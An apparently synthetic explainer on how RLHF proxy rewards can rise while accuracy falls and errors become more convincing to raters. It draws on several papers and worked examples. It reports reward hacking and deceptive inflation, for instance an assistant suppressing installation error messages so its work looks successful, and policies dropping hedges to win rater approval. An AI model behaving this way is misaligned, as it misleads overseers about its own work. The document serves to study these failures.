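# Why a rising proxy reward can coexist with more persuasive factual errors, and how to test for it before release

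## What is a proxy reward, and what does it stand in for?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train a chat model to give answers people like. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for something the developer cares about more but cannot measure on millions of answers, such as whether each answer is true.

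*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reprints an example of the comparisons that go into the score. It comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, replied "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, with the caveat that this was correct as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The rater picked GPT-4's correct answer.

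Suppose the wrong answer were better written. It states that Jacob Zuma is president, that he took office in May 2009 and that he had earlier served as deputy president under Thabo Mbeki. It contains no hedge, and two of its three claims are true. The rater has three minutes, no special knowledge of South African politics and other pairs still to compare. The other answer opens with a disclaimer, so the Zuma answer seems better informed, and the rater chooses it.

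In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. They note that anonymous users who supply preference data may spend about a minute, so three minutes is not unusually short.

### From choices to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model in 2022. The developer starts with a base model, which can only continue a text, and fine-tunes it on about 10,000 example answers so that it replies to questions. Next, the developer collects prompts (33,000 for InstructGPT), has the model write several answers to each, asks raters which they prefer, and trains a reward model on their choices. Finally, the developer has the chat model answer prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), scores each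 answer with the reward model, and adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the chat model the *policy* at this stage because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Leading developers now run many rounds of training instead of the single pass used for InstructGPT.

To make a reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove its output layer and put in a small one that returns a single number for a prompt and an answer together. They fit those numbers to the raters' choices with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer 1 has the score r₁ and answer 2 the score r₂, the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 is

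P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the logistic function of the score difference. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as answer 1's score rises relative to answer 2's. Suppose the Zuma answer scores 1.5 and the Ramaphosa answer 0.4. The difference is 1.1 and e^(−1.1) is about 0.33, so the formula gives 1/1.33, or about 75%. The reward model therefore predicts that three in four raters would choose the Zuma answer, which is wrong.

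For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.29 if the rater chose Zuma and 1.39 if the rater chose Ramaphosa. Training adjusts the scores until the average penalty over all comparisons is small. The calculation does not include whether an answer is true, so if three in four raters prefer a false answer, a reward model that scores it 1.1 higher than the other answer fits their choices perfectly.

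The scores also have no natural zero. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the prediction at 75%, which is why Liu and colleagues stress that pairwise data can determine only differences between rewards. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices give little reason to think that a 1.5 on a question about presidents is better than a 0.9 on a request for a poem. A rise in the average reward is meaningful only if the reward model and the prompts have stayed the same.

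### How training enlarges a small gap

A policy that chases the score alone can drift towards odd answers, unlike anything the raters compared, where the reward model's predictions are poor. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's answers have moved from the starting model's. To compute it, we take the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting model, then average over many of the trained policy's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained policy more often gives answers that the starting model would rarely have written. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement, so a high β keeps the policy close to the starting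 model.

The smaller the penalty weight β, the more a given score gap shifts the policy. The optimal policy for this objective multiplies the starting odds between two answers by e^(score gap/β). With β at 1, a gap of 1.1 triples the odds of the Zuma answer against the Ramaphosa answer. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 60,000. If the starting model gave one Zuma answer for every thousand Ramaphosa answers, the optimal policy would give about sixty Zuma answers for every Ramaphosa answer. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that seemingly minor errors in a reward model can grow once a developer optimizes a policy against it.

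Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n answers, perhaps 16, from the policy and keep the one the reward model scores highest. The larger n is, the more strongly they select for the proxy reward.

### True outcome, rater verdict and proxy reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that people easily confuse when discussing RLHF. The true outcome is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer or a working program. Experts without a time limit can usually establish it, but they are too expensive to use for large-scale training. The rater verdict is the judgement of an ordinary evaluator under ordinary conditions. The proxy reward is a cheap automatic prediction of that verdict.

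| Quantity | Where it comes from | Ramaphosa answer | Zuma answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Experts without a time limit, or a trusted reference | Right | Wrong |
| Rater verdict | One person with three minutes | Loses | Wins |
| Proxy reward | The reward model | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The proxy reward approximates the raters' judgments, which themselves only approximate the truth. These two gaps need different remedies. Collecting more comparisons will bring the reward model closer to the raters, but not closer to the truth on questions where most raters make the same mistake.

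Each stage of the pipeline can introduce errors. If few prompts are factual questions with a definite answer, the reward model has few examples from which to learn the difference between true and false answers. The answer pairs can also introduce errors because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often incorrect and only better than the alternative shown. Some early projects had raters mark their preference on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, then reduced each rating to a win or loss before training. A slight preference for one answer's tone would then be recorded the same way as a preference based on a serious falsehood in the other.

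Raters' judgments can also be unreliable. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people under mental load take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Lambert adds that preferences can shift as someone works through many examples in a row, and that how an interface displays the choices affects which one people pick.

Fitting a single score hides disagreement among raters. If a quarter of them know South African politics and always reject the Zuma answer, while the rest always accept it, the Bradley-Terry fit is again a gap of 1.1 in favour of that answer. The gap would be the same if every rater had a 75% chance of choosing it, so the formula treats the informed raters' consistent rejections as random variation.

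In the last stage, the policy's answers keep changing as it trains, but the raters compared answers from an earlier version of the model. Lambert reports that preference data work best when they come from the model being trained or a closely related one, which suggests that reward models are less reliable on unfamiliar answers.

### Measures that do not depend on the reward model

A developer needs measures from outside the reward model to find out whether a higher score reflects better answers. One is *factual precision*, the share of an answer's checkable claims that are true. The Ramaphosa answer contains one checkable claim, which is true. The Zuma answer contains three, two of which are true, so it scores fairly well despite answering the question incorrectly. The developer therefore also needs a separate check on whether the main point is correct.

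The *rater false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right. If raters see 100 wrong answers and approve 40, the rate is 40%. The rate doesn't depend on how many wrong answers there are.

A *refusal* is a response that declines to answer the question, such as "I don't know". Since a refusal usually makes no factual claim, a model can avoid errors by refusing more often, without gaining any knowledge. An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades another model's answers. It costs far less than a panel of people but makes its own mistakes.

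### Rewards that a program can check

Developers no longer rely on preferences alone. Where a program can test the result, they reward the policy for passing the test. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, says that the program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and has fewer flaws for the policy to exploit than a learned reward model. It also acknowledges that programs mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness.

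Nvidia's technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) shows how the two kinds of reward are used together in a current system. During reinforcement learning, the developers send each sample to either a checking program or a reward model, depending on the task. A solution to a competitive-programming problem earns 1 if it gets full credit on the tests and 0 otherwise. For the larger model, Super, the developers then train several specialist versions. The chat version learns mainly from RLHF. A reward model compares each of its answers with a fixed answer from another model, Gemma 4, and averages the scores over a set of criteria. The developers also mix in training on when to abstain. They then merge the specialists into a single model by having each one teach it on a share of the prompts, with the chat specialist covering 20% in the first round and 30% in the second.

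Other developers produce the reward differently. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a weighted mix of signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model that April. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the single-number reward model with one that reasons before grading an answer against a rubric. The policy itself does the grading, and training improves both its answers and its grading. The DeepSeek developers call the resulting scores highly robust, though a model that grades its own work may well overlook the mistakes it is prone to make. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system with no reward model. Its developers used only prompts with an unambiguous automatic check, because they did not want the noise of a reward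 model to dominate training.

Some "checked" rewards still depend on a model's judgment. For its reasoning specialist, Nvidia used an LLM judge to verify answers in mathematics and science. A similar checker could grade an answer about who is president if someone supplied an up-to-date reference answer. A two-page explanation of a tax rule is much harder to check this way, and for requests like that the reward still depends mostly on the preferences of raters, or of models that imitate them.

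### Two claims that need separate evidence

Accuracy can fall while a proxy reward rises. Researchers call the stage at which more proxy reward brings a worse true outcome *overoptimization*. A separate problem is that the remaining errors can become more convincing, so raters accept a larger share of wrong answers as correct (a higher false positive rate).

The number of wrong answers a model gives and the share of them that raters accept can change independently. If a model gives 40 wrong answers in 100 and raters accept 16 of them, its false positive rate is 40%. If further training raises the number of wrong answers to 50 and raters accept 20, accuracy has fallen, but the false positive rate is still 40% and the errors are no harder to spot. If training instead cuts the number of wrong answers to 30 and raters accept 18, the false positive rate rises to 60%. The model is then more accurate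 than before, but raters accept more of its wrong answers.

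## How can the reward rise while the real result gets worse?

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows how a reward that looks accurate can still make a model worse. In the example, a model can give only three answers to a prompt. Answers A and B are common. Answer C is rare and is the worst of the three, but the reward model scores it highest.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
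|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the starting model gives it | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Quality (the probability that it is acceptable) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Proxy reward | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The reward tracks quality well for most of the starting model's answers. A and B make up 98% of them, and A is better than B and scores higher. Across all the answers, the correlation between reward and quality is about 0.88, so a developer who checked the reward model on a sample of them would have good reason to trust it.

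Gans calculates that as the penalty for moving away from the starting model approaches zero, RLHF trains this model to give C every time, and mean quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4. The best-of-n sampling calculation below shows what happens along the way. It is not in Gans's paper, but it uses only Gans's numbers.

The reward model picks C whenever C is among the n draws. The chance that every draw misses C is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of picking C is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It picks B only if all the draws are B, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. In every other case it picks A. With four draws, the probabilities are 0.8647 for A, 0.0576 for B and 0.0776 for C, and mean quality is

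0.8647 × 0.9 + 0.0576 × 0.6 + 0.0776 × 0.4 = 0.844

| Draws (n) | A | B | C | Mean reward | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 19 | 68.1% | under 0.1% | 31.9% | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 13.3% | under 0.1% | 86.7% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Up to four draws, drawing more answers mostly replaces B with A, which raises both reward and quality. Once B is nearly gone, the reward can rise further only by replacing A with C, and each replacement gains 0.02 in reward but loses 0.5 in quality. By 19 draws, the selected answers are slightly worse on average than a single random draw. Between 4 and 100 draws, mean reward rises by only 0.024, while mean quality falls by 0.378.

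This is overoptimization, which people often explain with Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." But an imperfect reward does not always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample. If a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, its ranking is still perfect, so best-of-n sampling cannot make the answers worse. Errors do harm when they favour some answers over others. In Gans's example, the reward is 0.28 below A's quality and 0.12 below B's, but 0.24 above C's, so the reward model overrates only the worst answer.

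Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n sampling to an auction, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They describe how the true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as selection gets stronger.

They also show that for a softened version of best-of-n, which usually but not always picks the top-scoring answer, quality peaks when the covariance between proxy reward and true reward reaches zero among the answers being selected at that point. The correlation of 0.88 in Gans's example therefore predicts only the first steps. Once the policy gives almost nothing but A and C, a higher reward always goes with lower quality. A developer who validates a reward model only on the starting model's answers would miss this, and needs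 to repeat the check on the trained policy's answers.

### Selecting on noise

Some of a reward model's error is random and unrelated to quality, so it scores one good answer a little too high and another a little too low. When a developer keeps the highest-scoring answers, some scored high because they are good and others because the error raised their scores.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this effect, which researchers call *regressional Goodhart*. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with a mean of zero. An answer's expected true reward is then

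expected true reward = proxy reward × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely the values spread. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, the fraction is one half. An answer that scores 2 has an expected true reward of 1, and an answer that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2. The developer gets half the improvement that the reward model predicts. The true reward still rises whenever the proxy reward does, so under these assumptions noise alone cannot make quality fall.

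In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed reward errors, where extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. With such errors, a policy could very rarely give an answer with an enormous error and otherwise behave like the starting model. Its average reward could be arbitrarily high with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, and its answers would be no better than before. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty keeps improving the true result, provided that quality has no upper limit.

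Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. When one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, the scores were close to a bell curve. They also searched for strings of tokens that would earn extreme rewards. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have required about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Neither test suggested that heavy tails are a problem for these models, but they think the independence assumption fails in practice.

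The assumption that the error is independent of quality matters more for explaining a real decline. If it holds, a better answer always has at least as good a chance of a high score as a worse one. Selecting high scores can waste effort, but it cannot bring average quality below that of a random draw. In Gans's example, average quality falls below that level at 19 draws because the error depends on which answer is drawn.

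### Moving to unfamiliar answers

Optimization can also produce more of the kinds of answers that a reward model scores least reliably. In Gans's example, if a developer built the reward model's training comparisons from random pairs of the starting model's answers, only about 4% of the pairs would include C. With best-of-100 sampling, 87% of the selected answers are C, so users mostly see a kind of answer that was rare in the reward model's training comparisons.

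A pattern that holds in the training data, such as longer answers being better, can stop holding once the policy goes beyond the range of that data. Gao and colleagues call this *extremal Goodhart*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes how this usually happens. Early in training, high reward goes with real quality. Strong optimization then moves the policy towards answers that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

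The true reward can fall even when the reward model misjudges only a small share of answers. Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, so errors among the top scores have a disproportionate effect. Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one prompt and built an artificial reward that was exactly right except among the highest scores, where they reversed it so that a higher score meant a worse answer. With best-of-n, the true reward rose and then fell as the number of draws grew. Even when they reversed only the top 5% of scores, a softer selection rule that they had tuned on the true reward did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws onward.

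Drawing more samples cannot make up for a poor reward model either. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the reward model's error limits what best-of-n sampling can guarantee, and that the number of samples needed to reach this limit depends on how often the starting model produces good answers.

Gao and colleagues describe two other ways a proxy can fail. The reward model may rely on a feature that accompanies quality without causing it, so adding more of it doesn't improve the answer. They expect this failure to behave much like noise. A sufficiently capable policy might also deliberately manipulate the reward model. They thought the models they used in 2022 were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not apply to systems that can.

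### Measuring the decline

To trace how the true result changes during optimization, researchers need trusted scores for a very large number of answers, and human judgments would be too expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, with best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

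The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold reward with two curves, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and the starting model's average gold reward is zero:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curves to the results. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward improves at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimization then lowers it. This β is unrelated to the penalty weight β in the RLHF objective.

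The gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n gold reward peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of d² = 4. Gao and colleagues calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling as log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to about 150 draws. At d = 4, the gold reward is back to its starting value of zero.

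Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 draws. They then ran one with up to 60,000 draws, and the curve predicted the results well.

With larger proxy reward models, the gold reward peaked higher and declined more gently. More training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Policy size made less difference than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

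Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to produce the same improvement or the same decline. A KL divergence of 10 can therefore be well past the peak for best-of-n sampling but well before it for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that increase the KL divergence without affecting either reward, and that a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour.

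### What a KL penalty can do

In Gans's example, a KL penalty can work well. With a penalty weight of 0.04, the optimal policy gives A 91% of the time and mean quality is 0.861, which is better than best-of-4. Mean quality falls to 0.784 with a weight of 0.01 and to 0.555 with 0.005. The mean reward rises each time the weight is lowered, even though 0.04 gives the best quality of the three settings.

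In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping. They trained policies with several penalty weights and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model. A stronger penalty made the policy converge sooner. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence without measurably raising the gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they used no penalty in their other reinforcement learning experiments.

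If the penalty does only what early stopping does, it limits the damage from a flawed reward without improving the reward. The developer still has to decide where to stop, which requires some measure of the true result. Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing the number of draws also requires this, since it needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores.

Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers addresses the problem of unfamiliar answers more directly. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold reward should increase by βd log k. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. By the same calculation, new rounds do not reduce the part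 of the shortfall that comes from selecting on noise.

### How far to optimize

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not describe the relationship neatly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since proposed a law for it. The gain in gold reward over the starting model grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

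M is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data. K is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence that the developer allows between the trained policy and the starting model. The smaller of log M and K limits the gain. While K is smaller, further optimization increases the gain, although doubling it takes four times the KL divergence. Once K is larger than log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support more improvement, and the developer risks optimizing for the reward model's mistakes.

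The logarithm comes from treating optimization as a search for the best of many random answers. The theory models each answer's gold reward as a random draw from a bell curve. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so at best the developer learns which of those is the best. The highest of many draws from a bell curve increases very slowly, in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √log M by only 40%. Doubling the gain achievable with 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion, comparisons.

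Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget close to log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Developers are unlikely to know p, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one from scratch. A developer who collects ten times as many comparisons can add log 10, or about 2.3, to the KL budget, whatever p is. For best-of-n sampling, that means about ten times as many draws. A developer who strengthens optimization from one release to the next without collecting more comparisons is moving towards the point where further optimization stops improving the real result.

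To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached. A curve based on √log M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, including when random noise had changed a third of the preference labels, while a curve based on √M accounted for about 80% at most. The evidence for taking the square root of log M is weaker, because log M alone fitted about as well with the smallest proxy, and √log M had a clear advantage only with the larger proxies and noise-free labels.

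The law describes the height of the peak but not how steeply quality falls beyond it. Aouad and colleagues imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting the starting model's answers according to their proxy reward, rather than training a policy, and they did not use human preferences. This gives the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, but real training may differ.

### Training without a separate reward model

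Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen answer in each pair relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. These methods have no separate score to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall.

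They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one written by a person. Quality rose and then fell as they let the models move further from their starting point. With the loosest settings, quality often peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the training data. The smallest model began to decline almost at once, whereas the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. The reinforcement learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these results well, although a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

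Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with another three-answer example. Suppose the data contain two comparisons, and the rater preferred answer 1 to answer 2 in one and answer 2 to answer 1 in the other. A policy that splits its answers evenly between the two and a policy that always gives answer 3, which no rater saw, score equally well under DPO. The comparisons constrain only the relative probability of answers 1 and 2, so the policy can move probability to other answers. In a small simulation, all three methods moved a substantial amount of probability to sequences outside the data.

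During training with DPO and SLiC, how accurately a model's implied scores predicted the raters' choices had little or no correlation with how good its summaries were.

### A gold model is not a fact-checker

The gold reward in these experiments is another model's judgment. Gao and colleagues' gold model learned from human preferences, so it can share the raters' blind spots. They acknowledge that their experiments don't cover the gap between what raters choose and what people actually want, including cases where an answer only appears to be right.

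One example from the paper shows that the gold reward can be higher for a wrong answer than for the right one. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, best-of-n sampling selected "A sponge", the right answer, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 draws, it selected a description of a tornado. The proxy reward rose to 0.90 and the gold reward fell to −0.34, as one would expect from overoptimization. With 30,000 draws, it selected an answer about potholes, which is wrong. The proxy reward was 0.95, and the gold reward was 0.55, higher than for the sponge. Scores on a single question are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions, but an average gold reward still measures preference, not how many answers are true.

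The later work has the same limit. Aouad and colleagues used a larger reward model as their gold standard, and Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4's preferences between summaries. These experiments establish that optimizing a proxy can lower a quality the proxy was supposed to track, but not that factual accuracy is what declines. An answer might lose gold reward because it is repetitive or off the point even though every claim in it is true, and a policy might become less accurate without losing any gold reward.

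*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning and tested on 84 held-out questions early in the run. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy, the true outcome, fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01, so a low reading did not rule out a loss of accuracy. By the end of training, on a set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. The paper calls this behaviour strategic abstention, so some of the lost accuracy may come from questions the model stopped answering rather than from more false statements.

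## Why would the remaining errors become more convincing?

Raters usually mark an answer down when they notice an error, so training on their judgements makes those errors rarer. The errors they miss can become more common, because answers containing them earn as much reward as right answers.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions before and after training. Raters approve every right answer, along with every wrong answer whose error they miss.

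| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 58 |
| Wrong, and raters notice | 30 | 12 |
| Wrong, and raters miss it | 10 | 30 |
| Answers approved | 70 | 88 |
| Rater false positive rate | 10 of 40, or 25% | 30 of 42, or 71% |

The model now gives two fewer right answers than before, and three times as many wrong answers that raters accept. Approval has still risen by 18 points, so a developer who looked only at approval would think the model had improved.

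Selection alone can explain the higher false positive rate but not the lost accuracy. Suppose training triples the odds of an approved answer against a rejected one. If the 100 original answers were all to one question, 75% of the trained policy's answers would be right, 12.5% would have errors that raters notice and 12.5% would have errors that they miss. Accuracy would rise, but so would the false positive rate, from 25% to 50%. Suppose instead that the answers were to 100 different questions, and that the model always gets 60 of them right and never gets the other 40 right. On those 40, training has no right answers to reinforce, so it can only replace errors that raters notice with errors that they miss. The false positive rate again rises to 50%, and accuracy stays at 60%.

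Accuracy falls only if wrong answers replace right ones. That could happen if raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged right one, or if a style the policy learned on hard questions spreads to questions it used to answer correctly.

The argument also depends on raters' misses following a pattern. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers used as rewards, and their reasoning carries over to human raters. Random approvals, like random noise in a reward model's scores, favour no particular kind of wrong answer, and being right still pays better. On average, the advantage of a right answer over a wrong one is

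advantage of being right = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

where the false negative rate is the share of right answers that the checker rejects. In the example above, that rate is zero, so the advantage is 0.75 before training and 0.29 afterwards. As the policy shifts towards errors that raters miss, it has less to gain from being right.

Gupta and Joshi found that random grading errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that a policy can learn to trigger can make it collapse. They cite an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly approved answers containing the word "python". The policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a checker that lacked the flaw. The policy did not exploit a similar flaw that worked only half the time. A tired rater who misses errors at random is therefore less of a problem than one who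 reliably trusts a confident tone.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may miss an error because they can't see the evidence of it. For example, a chatbot might search the web and misreport a page that the rater never sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation mathematically. In its model, a person sees part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers the work they expect to be better. RLHF then trains the policy to produce work that looks good to that person.

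Each piece of work has a true value and an apparent value, which is what the person expects it to be worth. If the apparent value is higher, the difference is the overestimation error. If the true value is higher, the difference is the underestimation error. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the person overestimates the policy's work more, on average, and the work looks better.
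- *Overjustification*: the person underestimates the policy's work less, on average, and the work is actually worse.

Lang and colleagues prove that deceptive inflation, overjustification or both must appear whenever RLHF leads to the wrong policy. More exactly, a policy that maximizes apparent value but not true value must show at least one of these problems when compared with a policy that maximizes true value but not apparent value. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the person giving feedback. To link it to RLHF, Lang and colleagues also assume unlimited comparisons and that the person's choices follow the logistic formula applied to apparent value.

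The result follows from simple arithmetic:

apparent value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error

The policy from RLHF looks better than the truly optimal policy but performs worse. Its average overestimation error must therefore be higher, or its average underestimation error lower. If overestimation is higher, the policy shows deceptive inflation, because its work also looks better. If underestimation is lower, it shows overjustification, because its work is also worse.

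In both of Lang and colleagues' main examples, an assistant installs software while the user sees only a log. In the first, an example of deceptive inflation, an installation may fail, and the assistant can suppress the error messages. A log with no messages could mean that the assistant hid a failure or never attempted the installation. If the user thinks hiding is unlikely, the assistant earns more reward by suppressing errors than by letting them show.

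In the second example, a successful installation produces no message, so a sceptical user assumes the assistant skipped it. The assistant can prove it did the work by turning on detailed logging, but this is overjustification, because the user would rather not have the long log. A chat model might do something similar by padding a correct one-line answer with three paragraphs of justification.

In small simulations of these examples, the policy switched behaviour almost exactly where the theory predicted. Lang and colleagues also tried a reward-learning method that accounts for what the person cannot see. It found the best policy in three of four test cases, while standard RLHF found it in none. However, using the method requires knowing what the person believes about the hidden events, which a developer would rarely know for thousands of raters. The theorem does not predict how large either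 effect will be in a chat model.

### Confident wording

Errors can also escape notice when evaluators can see the whole answer. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an assertive tone makes factual errors harder to spot. The researchers had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious and uncertain in some answers and authoritative and persuasive in others. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in each answer. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves and called the results expert annotations.

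| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: experts |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The percentages are shares of answers, excluding refusals. Crowdworkers saw more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the experts saw fewer. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. In the assertive answers, the experts found about eleven times as many errors as the crowdworkers.

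The experts checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between their 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. That is weak evidence that assertive answers contain more errors, but the evidence that crowdworkers overlook errors in them is much stronger.

Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the answers for quality and for assertiveness, and the two ratings correlated at 0.68. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, also sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Because the models also differed in other ways, Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness.

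Recent reward models still give confident wording higher scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers to factual and mathematical questions. All five reward models tested scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained on such scores can gain reward by dropping its hedges, whether or not its answers are right.

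It is less clear that people penalize hedging. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 answers from PRISM, the dataset that included the question about South Africa's president, and compared the ratings, from 1 to 100, of answers to the same prompt. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference to the ratings. Refusals and disclaimers about being an AI lowered ratings by about 2 points for a typical difference between answers.

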